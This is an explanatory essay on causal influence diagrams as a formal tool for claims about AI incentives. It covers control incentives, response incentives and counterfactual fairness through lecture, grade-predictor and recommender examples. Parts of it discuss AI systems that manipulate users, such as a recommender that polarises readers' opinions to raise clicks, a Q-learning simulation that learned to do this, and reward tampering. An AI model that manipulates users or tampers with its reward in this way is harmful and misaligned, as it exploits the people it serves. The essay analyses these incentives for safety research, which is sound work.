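# Causal influence diagrams as a language for claims about AI incentives

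## Background: diagrams of decisions and what an incentive claim says

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, the quantities the agent tries to maximise (its utilities) and other relevant variables. Its arrows show causal influence between variables, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out when an AI system stands to gain by influencing its surroundings and, above all, when it does not. They arrive at claims such as "this recommender has no incentive to change its users' opinions" or "this agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward".

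Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed them in the 1980s to help people lay out hard choices and make them better. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead takes an agent and its objective as given, and uses the diagram to predict how a machine learning system would behave once it became good at that objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same method to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

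The analysis is appealing partly because it requires no knowledge of the system's internals. It assumes only that the agent is "smart enough", in the words of *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), to do what helps it reach its goals. That is a large assumption to make about a trained neural network, and part of what follows is about how much of an incentive claim still holds without it.

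### A sentence with several meanings

"The system has no incentive to influence X" could mean several things. It could mean that the system would gain nothing even if it could set X at will. It could mean that the system gains nothing from whatever influence over X it actually has, perhaps because it has none. Or it could be a prediction that a well-trained system will leave X alone.

These meanings differ even in simple cases. Carey and colleagues mention a chess program that would benefit greatly if its opponent resigned immediately but has no move that brings this about. The program has an incentive to influence the resignation under the first meaning but not the second. Another example is a lecturer who puts lectures online to raise test scores and thereby empties the campus café. The lecturer's objective does not depend on the café, so there is no incentive to influence it under either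 of the first two meanings, but it would still be wrong to predict that the café will be unaffected. Anyone who wants to prove a claim about incentives therefore has to choose a meaning first.

### A lecture as a causal model

In the running example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The diagram has three variables: this decision, attendance and test scores. One arrow runs from the decision to attendance, and another from attendance to test scores. A third runs directly from the decision to test scores, since students can revise from a recording.

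Suppose, with invented numbers, that attendance is either full or poor. It is always poor when the lecture is online. Otherwise it is full, except that one time in ten it is poor because flu keeps students at home. The average score is 50 points, plus 20 if attendance is full, plus 10 if the lecture is online.

This is almost a *structural causal model*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. In such a model, each variable of interest has a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from one background variable of its own. All the randomness comes from the background variables, which are independent of one another. Here the flu is the background variable for attendance. Once the background values are fixed, all the other values can be calculated. Only the function for the lecturer's decision is missing. If the lecturer never puts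 lectures online, the expected score is 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68.

An *intervention* replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves all the other functions unchanged. If a dean forces the lecture online, attendance falls and the score comes to 60. If the dean makes attendance compulsory, the score changes but the lecturer's decision does not, because influence runs only forwards along the arrows. Observing a variable, however, can also provide evidence about its causes. Low attendance is good evidence that the lecture went online, even though forcing attendance down would not move the lecture online.

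A *nested counterfactual* sets a variable to the value it would have had under some other intervention. For example, we can ask what the score would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been had the lecture gone online. The score is 50, because students stay away as though there were a recording, but there is none. No choice open to the lecturer produces this situation, which is why it is useful for isolating the part of the decision's effect that runs through attendance. Of the 68 points the lecturer expects, 18 depend on the decision's effect on attendance.

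### Adding a decision-maker

In a structural causal model, every variable already has a function that determines it, so none is left for an agent to choose. Influence diagrams add decision nodes and utility nodes. In Howard's tradition, the arrows may represent statistical dependence without causation. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to reflect the causal structure of the environment. They define a causal influence diagram as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes divide into decisions, utilities (which have no outgoing arrows) and everything else.

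The diagram contains no numbers. A *structural causal influence model* adds them by combining the diagram with a function for every node except the decision and a probability distribution over the background variables. A *policy* is a rule for the decision that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and it may use a private source of randomness. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and nested counterfactuals are well defined in it. An *optimal policy* maximises expected total utility. If the test score is the lecturer's utility, the optimal policy is to keep the lecture offline, which gives 68 points rather than 60.

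One graph is compatible with many models. For example, the three arrows stay the same whether attendance is worth 40 points or nothing. Nearly every misreading of an incentive claim comes from confusing a statement about a graph with a statement about one of its models.

The definitions below cover a single decision. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because one can treat the choice of an entire policy as the decision, and so fit in an agent that acts many times. There is a price. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, point out, the analyst can then no longer say which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to hold all the other decisions fixed and study one of them, which goes wrong if the others would adapt. (Mechanised causal graphs, which have an extra node for the rule behind each variable, are a later attempt to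 deal with this.)

### The definition

Carey and colleagues define a control incentive as follows. There is a control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there exist a decision context $\mathbf{pa}$ (a set of observed values with positive probability) and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}\,].$$

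The right side is the utility the agent expects when it follows its policy. The left side is the expected utility in a nested counterfactual, where $X$ takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else still responds to the decision the agent actually made. *Incentives from a causal perspective* illustrates this by splitting the agent's decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes expected utility, there is a control incentive on $X$. For the lecturer, the two sides are 50 and 68, so there is a control incentive on attendance. Statisticians who study mediation call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect.

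The phrase "there exist" deserves some attention, because the 2021 paper prints the same inequality and attaches no quantifier to $d$. It cannot mean "for every $d$". One of the possible values of $d$ is the decision that the policy takes anyway, and for that value the two sides are equal. Since a finite model with one decision always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, no variable in any model would ever pass the test. Nor should $d$ be fixed before the policy. Suppose a lecturer can use either of two rooms, the students go wherever a sign on the door sends them, and the class works only if both end up in the same room. Both rooms are optimal. For a lecturer in room one, the only alternative that makes a difference is a sign for room two, and for a lecturer in room two it is the reverse. No single $d$ works for both, yet the sign is plainly what makes the class possible. The 2020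 wording, which lets $d$ vary from policy to policy, gets this right. (The 2021 version also fixes the decision context in advance, where the 2020 version lets it vary. This makes no difference to the graphical results.)

So the definition is precise. It is also a little odd, in ways that matter for anyone who reads a claim built on it.

To begin with, the inequality says "differs from", where one might have expected "is lower than". Change the lecture example so that a recording is worth 30 points. Now the optimal policy is to go online, for 80 points against 68. With the recording up and attendance as it would have been offline, the expected score is 98. Since 98 is not 80, there is still a control incentive on attendance, although the optimal decision makes attendance worse and loses points by doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes control incentives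 as a formal version of which variables the agent "wants" to influence. That gloss suits the original lecturer rather well. It suits this one badly, if "wants to influence" is supposed to explain the decision. Everitt and colleagues concede something close to this in 2021, when they call a rival notion of intention, due to Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, more refined than their own. It picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. (They add that its definition is not properly formal.)

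The words "every optimal policy" cause a different problem. Suppose there is no flu, and the class either passes or fails. It passes if there is a recording or if students attend. The class passes regardless of attendance if the lecturer goes online, but only because students attend if the lecturer stays offline. Both policies are optimal and only one depends on attendance, so by the definition there is no control incentive on attendance. Yet a training process could settle on either policy, and a lecturer who follows the offline one relies completely on attendance.

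The definition also excludes the café. Everitt and colleagues state that control incentives ignore side effects, so every optimal policy may push a variable in the same direction without any incentive to control it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, added a separate notion, the impact incentive, that covers both kinds of influence.

### Finding the incentive in the graph

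Checking the definition directly takes numbers, and for most AI systems nobody has them. The main result about control incentives removes the need for numbers in one direction. A diagram *admits* a control incentive on $X$ if at least one model with that graph has one. Both papers prove that a single-decision diagram admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through $X$:

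$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

A directed path follows the arrows forwards, through as many intermediate nodes as it likes.

To prove the "only if" half, take any model with the given graph, any policy, and any setting of the background variables, and suppose that no such path exists. Then a path is missing either between the decision and $X$ or between $X$ and the utilities.

If there is no path from the decision to $X$, the decision does not affect the value of $X$. The model computes that value from the values of $X$'s parents, theirs from their own parents, and so on, without ever using the decision. $X$ therefore has the same value whether the agent chooses $d$ or something else, and setting $X$ to "the value it would have had under $d$" changes neither $X$ nor the utility. In a longer version of the lecture example, student illness is such a variable. It affects attendance,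 and through attendance the score, but the lecturer has no effect on who falls ill.

Suppose instead that there is no path from $X$ to any utility, as with the café. Then $X$ never enters the calculation of utility, so setting it to any value, including the value it would have had under $d$, does not change the result.

Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for every setting of the background variables. Their expectations are therefore equal in every decision context, and there is no control incentive.

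Proving the "if" half requires one model with a control incentive for each graph that contains such a path. Carey and colleagues construct a simple one in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ is instead set to the value it would have had under the decision 0, the variables after it on the path copy that 0 and utility falls to 0. The model therefore has a control incentive on $X$.

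### What a path proves, and what a missing path proves

The first half of the theorem is soundness, which means that if the path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive. The second half is completeness, which means that if the path is present, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. That model may be very unlike the system under study, for example an artificial model in which every variable copies its neighbour.

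A missing path establishes that the incentive is absent, but the presence of a path establishes only that the graph does not rule the incentive out. In the lecture example, if attendance is worth zero points, the diagram still contains the path but the incentive is gone. Carey's thesis rightly describes the criteria as ways of *ruling out* incentives, complete in the sense that they do so whenever the graph alone allows it. No other test that uses only the graph can correctly rule out more, so an analyst who wants to know more needs numbers as well.

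Writers in the field do not always keep to this distinction. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, discusses a diagram with a starting state, an action, a resulting state and a reward, and says that the resulting state and the reward "have" a control incentive. Strictly speaking, the diagram only *admits* one, because it has no functions attached. The wording does little harm here, since it is hard to think of a sensible model in which the reward does not matter to the agent. But in a less obvious case, the same wording would lead readers to mistake "we could not exclude this" for "the system will try to do this".

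The graph also cannot be used to compare the strength of two incentives, which Everitt and colleagues (2021) list among the method's limits. A path along which the agent could gain a millionth of a point looks the same as one along which it could gain every available point. This pushes designers working on safety to cut the path behind an unwanted incentive rather than weaken the incentive, because only cutting the path gives them a proof.

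The proof of soundness also establishes more than the theorem states. It applies to any policy, not only an optimal one, and it shows that utility is the same for each setting of the background variables, not only on average. A missing path therefore means that no policy, even a half-trained or random one, earns any utility through its effect on $X$.

By contrast, the pass-or-fail example did not meet the definition of a control incentive, because one of the lecturer's two optimal policies did not depend on attendance. The other depended only on attendance, and it would have been impossible if the path had been missing from the graph. "There is no control incentive on X" therefore has a weak reading, that some optimal policy does not rely on controlling X, and a strong reading, that no policy can do better by controlling X. A proof from the graph supports the strong reading, which is more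 useful because trained systems are seldom optimal and nobody chooses which optimum training will find.

Even so, the theorem is about the utility node in the diagram. If a trained system has come to pursue something other than the objective its designers wrote, the theorem still holds for the written objective but doesn't apply to the one the system pursues. And if the decision can affect $X$ but $X$ has no path to utility, the agent can still change $X$. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if none of the variables act as "proxies" for one another. Suppose a lecturer's score and the crowding in the lecture hall both depend on attendance. Crowding has no path to the score, so there is no control incentive on it in the diagram. But a lecturer who wants high attendance makes the same choices as one who wants crowding.

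### Value of control

The first meaning of "incentive", what the system would gain if it could set X at will, has a definition of its own, and it is older. A variable has *value of control* if the agent could expect more utility by choosing that variable's function as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}],$$

where $g$ is a new function for $X$ that takes the same inputs as the old one. A lecturer who could abolish the flu would expect 70 points in place of 68, so illness has value of control. There is no control incentive on it, because the lecturer's decision does not reach it. The chess opponent's resignation has value of control for the same reason, and so does the starting state in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*: a better start would help, but the agent acts only afterwards.

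The terminology has changed between papers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used "intervention incentive" for what later papers call value of control. The 2020 paper introduced "control incentive" for the narrower notion, which the 2021 paper renamed "instrumental control incentive" to stress that the control is a means to utility.

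Value of control also has a graphical test. One first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that an optimal policy can ignore. The diagram then admits value of control for $X$ if and only if a directed path remains from $X$ to a utility. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. The system sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so one deletes its arrow into the recommendation. This removes the only path from the estimate to fitness, so the estimate has no value of control. The tracker's firmware still has a path to fitness through the step count and the recommendation, because better firmware would make the count more accurate and so improve the advice.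 But the recommendation has no effect on the firmware, so there can be no control incentive on the firmware.

*Agent Incentives* calls the control incentive a refinement of value of control, restricted to variables that the agent can influence. This holds for graphs, because any variable on a path from the decision to utility has a path to utility itself. It can fail in an individual model if the agent already gets everything it can from a variable and so would gain nothing from more control over it. For example, if we remove the flu and the benefit of the recording from the lecturer's model, the score is 50 plus 20 for full attendance. The lecturer stays offline and gets 70, the most that the model allows. Direct control over attendance could not raise the score, so attendance has no value of control. But the score would be 50 if attendance were what it would have been online, so there is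 a control incentive on attendance.

Everitt and colleagues argued in 2019 that value of control is useful in a safety analysis even though it flags variables that the agent cannot influence. If the diagram is correct, a variable that the decision cannot reach is no cause for concern. But diagrams are approximations, and an agent may find a route that the designers left out. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. Nobody drawing a diagram of that game would have included an arrow from the player's moves to the program itself. When a variable has value of control but no control incentive, the safety claim depends on the decision having no influence over that variable in reality, as well as in the diagram.

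### Where the arrows come from

The discussion so far takes the diagram as given, but data alone may not determine it. In the first lecture example, without the flu, offline lectures have full attendance and a score of 70, while online lectures have poor attendance and a score of 60. One analyst draws an arrow from attendance to the score. Another leaves it out and makes the score depend only on the lecturer's decision. Both diagrams fit the records of past lectures equally well, and would continue to do so whatever policy the lecturer adopted. Yet there is a control incentive on attendance in the first diagram, while the criterion rules it out in the second.

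An appendix to *Agent Incentives* makes this point with an abstract pair of diagrams, and it explains why Everitt and colleagues insist that every arrow be causal. Earlier work on influence diagrams used a weaker standard, under which both drawings count as correct. To tell them apart, someone has to change attendance by some means other than the recording, such as taking a register, and see whether scores change.

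The same paper lists the need to know the causal structure as one of the method's limits, but notes that in AI systems many causal relationships follow from design choices. This is more true of some arrows in a diagram than others. The engineers who build a recommender know which signals its reward depends on, because they wrote the code that computes it. But they cannot tell from the code whether the posts it recommends change what people believe, because that depends on the people.

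## A grade predictor and the attributes it responds to

A control incentive concerns how a decision affects the world. When people call a prediction unfair, they usually object to influence in the other direction, where something about a person, such as race, has affected the decision. Everitt and colleagues extend the diagrams to this question with the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

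In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the true one:

$$\text{race} \to \text{high school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{predicted grade}.$$

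The model takes each applicant's high school and gender as inputs, so two more arrows run from these to the predicted grade. Race can therefore affect the prediction through the school, and gender can affect it directly. The remaining question is which of these routes an accurate predictor has to use.

### Inputs worth having

An input is useless if, given the other inputs and the prediction, it carries no further information about how accurate the prediction will be. *d-separation* is a way to check this on the graph. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. If the path passes through $W$ as a chain ($\to W \to$) or a fork ($\leftarrow W \to$), knowing $W$ blocks it. If two arrows collide at $W$ ($\to W \leftarrow$), the path is blocked unless $W$ or one of its descendants is known. (Two coin tosses are independent, but if a bell rings whenever they match, anyone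 who hears it can infer one coin from the other.) If the known variables block every path between two variables, they d-separate the pair, and the two are independent given the known variables in every model with that graph.

An observation $X$ is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect:

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

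Gender has two paths to accuracy. The first runs through the predicted grade, and knowing the prediction blocks it. The second runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education and the true grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path there, but knowing the high school blocks the path at the next step. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. High school is requisite because it has an open path to accuracy through education and the true grade, neither of which is an input to the model.

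Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations, as in the test for value of control, produces the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Here, that removes only the arrow from gender to the predicted grade.

The same test works for variables that the model does not observe. A variable has *value of information* if observing it before deciding would raise the agent's best attainable utility. A diagram admits value of information for a variable if and only if the variable would be requisite once an arrow was added from it to the decision. The variable must not be downstream of the decision, or the new arrow would create a cycle. In the university's diagram, education passes this test but race fails it, because race adds no information about the grade once the school is known.

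### What every optimal predictor must respond to

A policy *responds* to $X$ if intervening on $X$ changes the decision for some setting of the background variables. There is a *response incentive* on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision.

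The minimal reduction keeps the path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. The reduction removes the only arrow from gender, so there can be no response incentive on gender. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive on race by hiding the high school from the model, which leaves no path from race to the prediction. But the school was the only useful input, and a model given only gender can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone.

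These verdicts should be read in light of the soundness proof, which shows only that some optimal policy does not respond to $X$. Other optimal policies may respond to it. The proof starts with any optimal policy and fixes a value for each nonrequisite input, say "female" for gender, so that the new policy treats every applicant as if the record contained that value. The new policy is just as good because the nonrequisite inputs carried no useful information, and it cannot respond to anything that reaches the decision only through them.

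Like "no control incentive", "no response incentive" has a weak and a strong reading, but here a proof from the graph may support only the weak one. Once the university hides the high school, no predictor can respond to race, even a badly trained one, because the full diagram has no path from race to the prediction. Gender still has a path in the full diagram and loses it only in the minimal reduction, so some optimal predictor ignores gender, but others may use it.

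### Counterfactual fairness

The link to fairness runs through a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute $A$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every pair of attribute values $a, a'$ and every set of inputs $\mathbf{pa}$ that occurs together with $a$. The right side describes the decisions that applicants with these inputs and attribute $a$ actually receive. For the left side, one keeps what the evidence reveals about the applicants' background variables, sets the attribute to $a'$, and follows the consequences through the model, including any change of school.

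Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to $A$ if and only if there is a response incentive on $A$. Carey and colleagues had stated the theorem in an equivalent form, that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair if and only if there is no response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that unfairness is possible only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. The university's model could thus be unfair with respect to either attribute, but the diagram allows an incentive for unfairness only with respect to race.

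Value of information and response incentives give opposite results for race. If the model's inputs include the high school, the diagram admits a response incentive on race but no value of information. If the school is hidden, the diagram admits value of information for race, which is a clue to the school, but no response incentive. Everitt and colleagues warn that a model without access to the school may pick up race from unexpected correlations with its remaining inputs. Carey and colleagues also consider a stricter test, which finds an incentive for unfairness only if an attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. By that test, neither version of the university's model has an incentive to be unfair towards race, so the verdict can depend on the definition of fairness even when nobody disputes the diagram's arrows.

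### Two predictors with the same accuracy

The verdict on gender guarantees little, as an invented example shows. Half the students come from North High and half from South High, and a prediction counts as accurate only if it matches the letter grade exactly. Students from North get an A with probability 40%, a B with 40% and a C with 20%. Students from South get a B with probability 30% and a C with 70%. These probabilities don't depend on gender at either school.

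One predictor gives a B to everyone from North and a C to everyone from South. Another does the same, except that it gives men from North an A. Both predict the correct grade for 40% of North students and 70% of South students, or 55% overall, which is the highest possible accuracy. The first predictor is optimal without using gender, so there is no response incentive on gender. The second is also optimal, but it gives every woman from North a lower grade than every man from North. A training process based only on accuracy does not favor either predictor.

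Squared error breaks this tie, but only narrowly. If an A counts as 3 points, a B as 2 and a C as 1, the best prediction for a North student is the average, 2.2, with an expected squared error of 0.56. A predictor that gives men 2.3 and women 2.1 has an error of 0.57. Training could easily miss a difference that small. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) concede both points about their own related criteria: a graph can guarantee that some optimal policy lacks a property without guaranteeing that every optimal policy does, and trained models may be far from optimal.

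Near-ties in accuracy are common in practice. Researchers call a set of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that its members often differ substantially in fairness. A model drawn at random from the set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). Some legal scholars therefore argue that companies should have to search for less discriminatory models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) tests such a search on mortgage data, comparing families of models instead of only tuning one model. Most of this work measures disparities between groups, not a model's response to an attribute, but in both cases accuracy alone does not determine which model training produces.

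An easy fix for the university is to delete the gender field. Gender is nonrequisite, so an optimal predictor can be just as accurate without it. Deleting the field leaves no path in the diagram from gender to the prediction, so every predictor must ignore gender, not just some optimal one.

### When hiding gender makes things worse

That fix does not work in every diagram. Ashurst and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether students will pass the final test of a music course, using only the result of an initial test. Equal numbers of men and women have high aptitude. Among high-aptitude students, 95% pass the final test, compared with 5% of the rest, so the final results show no gender gap. But the initial test is biased, because all the high-aptitude men pass it and only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each gender pass the initial test.

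Under squared error, the best predictor gives students who passed the initial test a 0.905 chance of passing the final one, and the others about 0.1. More men pass the initial test, so the average prediction for men is 0.04 higher. Ashurst and colleagues call this *introduced total variation*, which is the size of the gap between two groups' average predictions minus the size of the gap between their average outcomes. It falls to zero if gender is also an input to the model, because the predictions can then account for a woman's failure being weaker evidence of low aptitude. The predicted chance of passing the final test rises from 0.1 to 0.14 for women who failed the initial test and falls from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed it.

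The graphical criterion is easy to meet. A diagram is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor introduces variation if and only if some requisite input is not d-separated from the attribute. With squared error, and other losses for which the expected outcome is an optimal prediction, the attribute must also not be an input itself and must have value of information. In the university example, race has no value of information when the high school is an input, so a predictor that is optimal under squared error responds to race but reproduces the existing gap in grades without widening it. A cruder loss can widen a gap. In another example from the paper, two groups' pass rates on a hiring test differ by 0.012, and a predictor that must output "pass" or "fail" increases this difference to 0.6.

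The two analyses can lead to opposite remedies. Adding gender to the music model's inputs removes the introduced variation, but every optimal predictor still responds to gender. Counterfactual fairness would require removing the initial test, the model's only useful input.

Influence through a relevant feature, such as a school or a degree, is not necessarily fair. Everitt and colleagues left incentives along particular paths to later work, and Ashurst and colleagues took them up. Suppose human reviewers value degrees in maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree and minimises squared error learns to give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. Calling the path through the degree "fair" would hide the model's use of the degree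 as a proxy for gender, even though the degree itself made no difference to the reviewers' scores.

Ashurst and colleagues also measured how often a model has an incentive when its diagram admits one. For each of the two kinds of loss, they generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met their criteria. Introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models with an all-or-nothing loss and 16% of those with the better-behaved kind. Randomly generated models are a poor guide to universities, but the results suggest that relying on the graph alone would produce many false alarms.

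### One more arrow

The analysis so far assumes that gender does not affect which school a student attends. If it does, perhaps because some schools favour one gender, the diagram needs an arrow from gender to high school. The gender field is still nonrequisite, since it adds no useful information once the school is given. But the minimal reduction now contains a directed path from gender through high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on gender.

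In the numerical case, suppose three-quarters of the men and one-quarter of the women attend North. Every optimal predictor still predicts an A or a B for North students and a C for South students. Some of the men at North would have gone to South if they had been women, and their predicted grade would then have been a C. This is true even if the predictor isn't given the gender field, so withholding that field no longer stops its predictions from responding to gender.

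Reversing a single arrow can remove a response incentive. *Agent Incentives* shows this with a pair of diagrams in its appendix on why arrows must be causal. Something similar could happen with a student's neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood determines the school, the university's model may have to respond to the neighbourhood. If parents choose a school first and then move nearby, the model does not have to, though the admissions records could look the same.

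Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data do not reliably settle such questions. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same census records to look for directed paths from personal attributes to salary. The first found a direct arrow from sex and several indirect paths. The second kept a direct path from sex but found none from race. The third confirmed a path only from marital status and left sex and race unresolved. Zanna and colleagues stress that a missing arrow in a learned graph is not evidence that there is no effect. Incentive analysis is particularly vulnerable to this mistake because all its guarantees depend on arrows being absent.

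Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, quantified the problem using synthetic data. They trained classifiers on two features, leaving out the sensitive attribute. They then inferred many possible graphs from resampled data and estimated how often a negative prediction would turn positive if the attribute changed. For the same logistic regression classifier, the average was 58% when they assumed only that the attribute comes before both features, and 0.4% (95% interval 0 to 6.7%) when they instead forbade a single arrow, from the attribute to the first feature. This narrow interval doesn't account for the possibility that the forbidden arrow exists, since it reflects only the disagreement among graphs that omit it.

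## A recommender system and its users' opinions

The second example in Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* is an algorithm that picks a series of posts for a user. These posts can change what the user thinks, whereas the grade predictor has no effect on the students' education in its diagram. The algorithm's designers want posts that suit the user's interests and so attract clicks. They do not want the algorithm to show polarising posts in order to make the user click more predictably.

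In the diagram, the user starts with some original opinions, and the algorithm observes only a model of them when it chooses the posts. The posts then act on the user's opinions. The utility is the number of clicks, which depends on both the posts and the influenced opinions:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The influenced opinions lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on them. It admits no control incentive on the original opinions, because users held those before seeing the posts. It still admits value of control for the original opinions, since a user who arrived with different ones might click more.

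### What a change of mind is worth

Some invented numbers show the incentive at work. A reader with moderate opinions sees one of two posts. The neutral post leaves the reader moderate, and moderate readers click on it with probability 0.5. The polarising post makes a moderate reader extreme with probability 0.5. Readers who become extreme click on it with probability 0.9, and readers who stay moderate click on it with probability 0.3. The polarising post therefore earns

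$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

clicks on average, against 0.5 for the neutral post, and the only optimal policy is to show it.

To check for a control incentive, we keep the polarising post on the screen but give the reader the opinion that the neutral post would have left. The reader is then certain to be moderate, and the click rate is 0.3. This differs from 0.6, so there is a control incentive on the reader's opinion. The informal gloss on the definition also fits in this case, because the change of mind is the only reason to show the polarising post, which would otherwise get fewer clicks than the neutral one.

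Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, that a recommender has an incentive to influence the reader's emotions even in a single interaction, because people typically read something before they decide whether to "like" it. The effect is stronger over longer interactions, which is where researchers have looked for it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a diagram for media recommenders that learn from the long-run results of their recommendations. Such a system usually keeps a summary of the user's recent behaviour, such as clicks per topic over the last hour, six hours and day. The simplest diagram contains only these summaries, the recommendations and the rewards. It has no node for the user's opinions, so it cannot be used to determine whether the system has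 an incentive to influence them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a thought experiment to argue that such a diagram leaves out the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable for the user's opinions, with an arrow into it from the previous recommendation and an arrow out of it to the next summary of clicks. They do not model how a recommendation changes an opinion. The first arrow means only that it might, which is enough to create the path.

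Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. It consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations and then show them content that matched their new views, which they clicked on more reliably. The simulated users were designed to be open to polarisation, so the experiment provides little evidence about how easily real readers change their minds. But it shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and act on this incentive without being told that users have opinions.

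### Paying for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose a different reward. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The utility now depends on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility:

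$$\text{posts} \to \text{predicted clicks} \leftarrow \text{model of original opinions}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions}.$$

Without that path, the diagram no longer admits a control incentive on influenced opinions. It still admits one on predicted clicks, so the recommender should continue to deliver posts that the user wants.

In the example, an accurate model of the original, moderate reader predicts 0.3 clicks for the polarising post and 0.5 for the neutral one, so the recommender shows the neutral post. This gets the platform 0.1 fewer clicks per post but leaves the reader's opinions unchanged.

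Everitt and colleagues say the proposal requires the model to predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of opinion changes from earlier posts. They suggest that designers could achieve this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered individually.

Whether the suggestion works depends on when opinions change. Suppose they change only after the click, and the reader sees three posts. Three neutral posts get 1.5 clicks on average. With three polarising posts, the first gets 0.3 clicks from a moderate reader. The second gets 0.6, because the reader is now extreme with probability 0.5, and the third gets 0.75, because that probability has risen to 0.75. The total is 1.65, so polarising the reader produces more actual clicks. A model trained only on posts offered individually predicts 0.3 for each polarising post, or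 0.9 in total, so the recommender stays neutral.

In the original example, however, the reader's opinion changes between seeing the post and clicking on it. The post still gets 0.6 clicks when offered individually, so the model learns to predict 0.6. The suggested training removes the influence of earlier posts on the prediction but not the influence of the post itself.

### One diagram, two click models

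*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, raised the most damaging objection to the 2021 claim, which is that it matters where the predictions come from. Engineers commonly fit the model that predicts clicks to records of what past users clicked on. If those users saw the polarising post, half of them became extreme before they decided whether to click. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.6 clicks for the post, and the recommender shows it, just as it did when its reward was actual clicks.

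The diagram is the same as before. The recommender's utility still depends only on the post and the model of the reader's original opinions, not on the opinion the reader ends up with. So the graphical criterion still rules out a control incentive.

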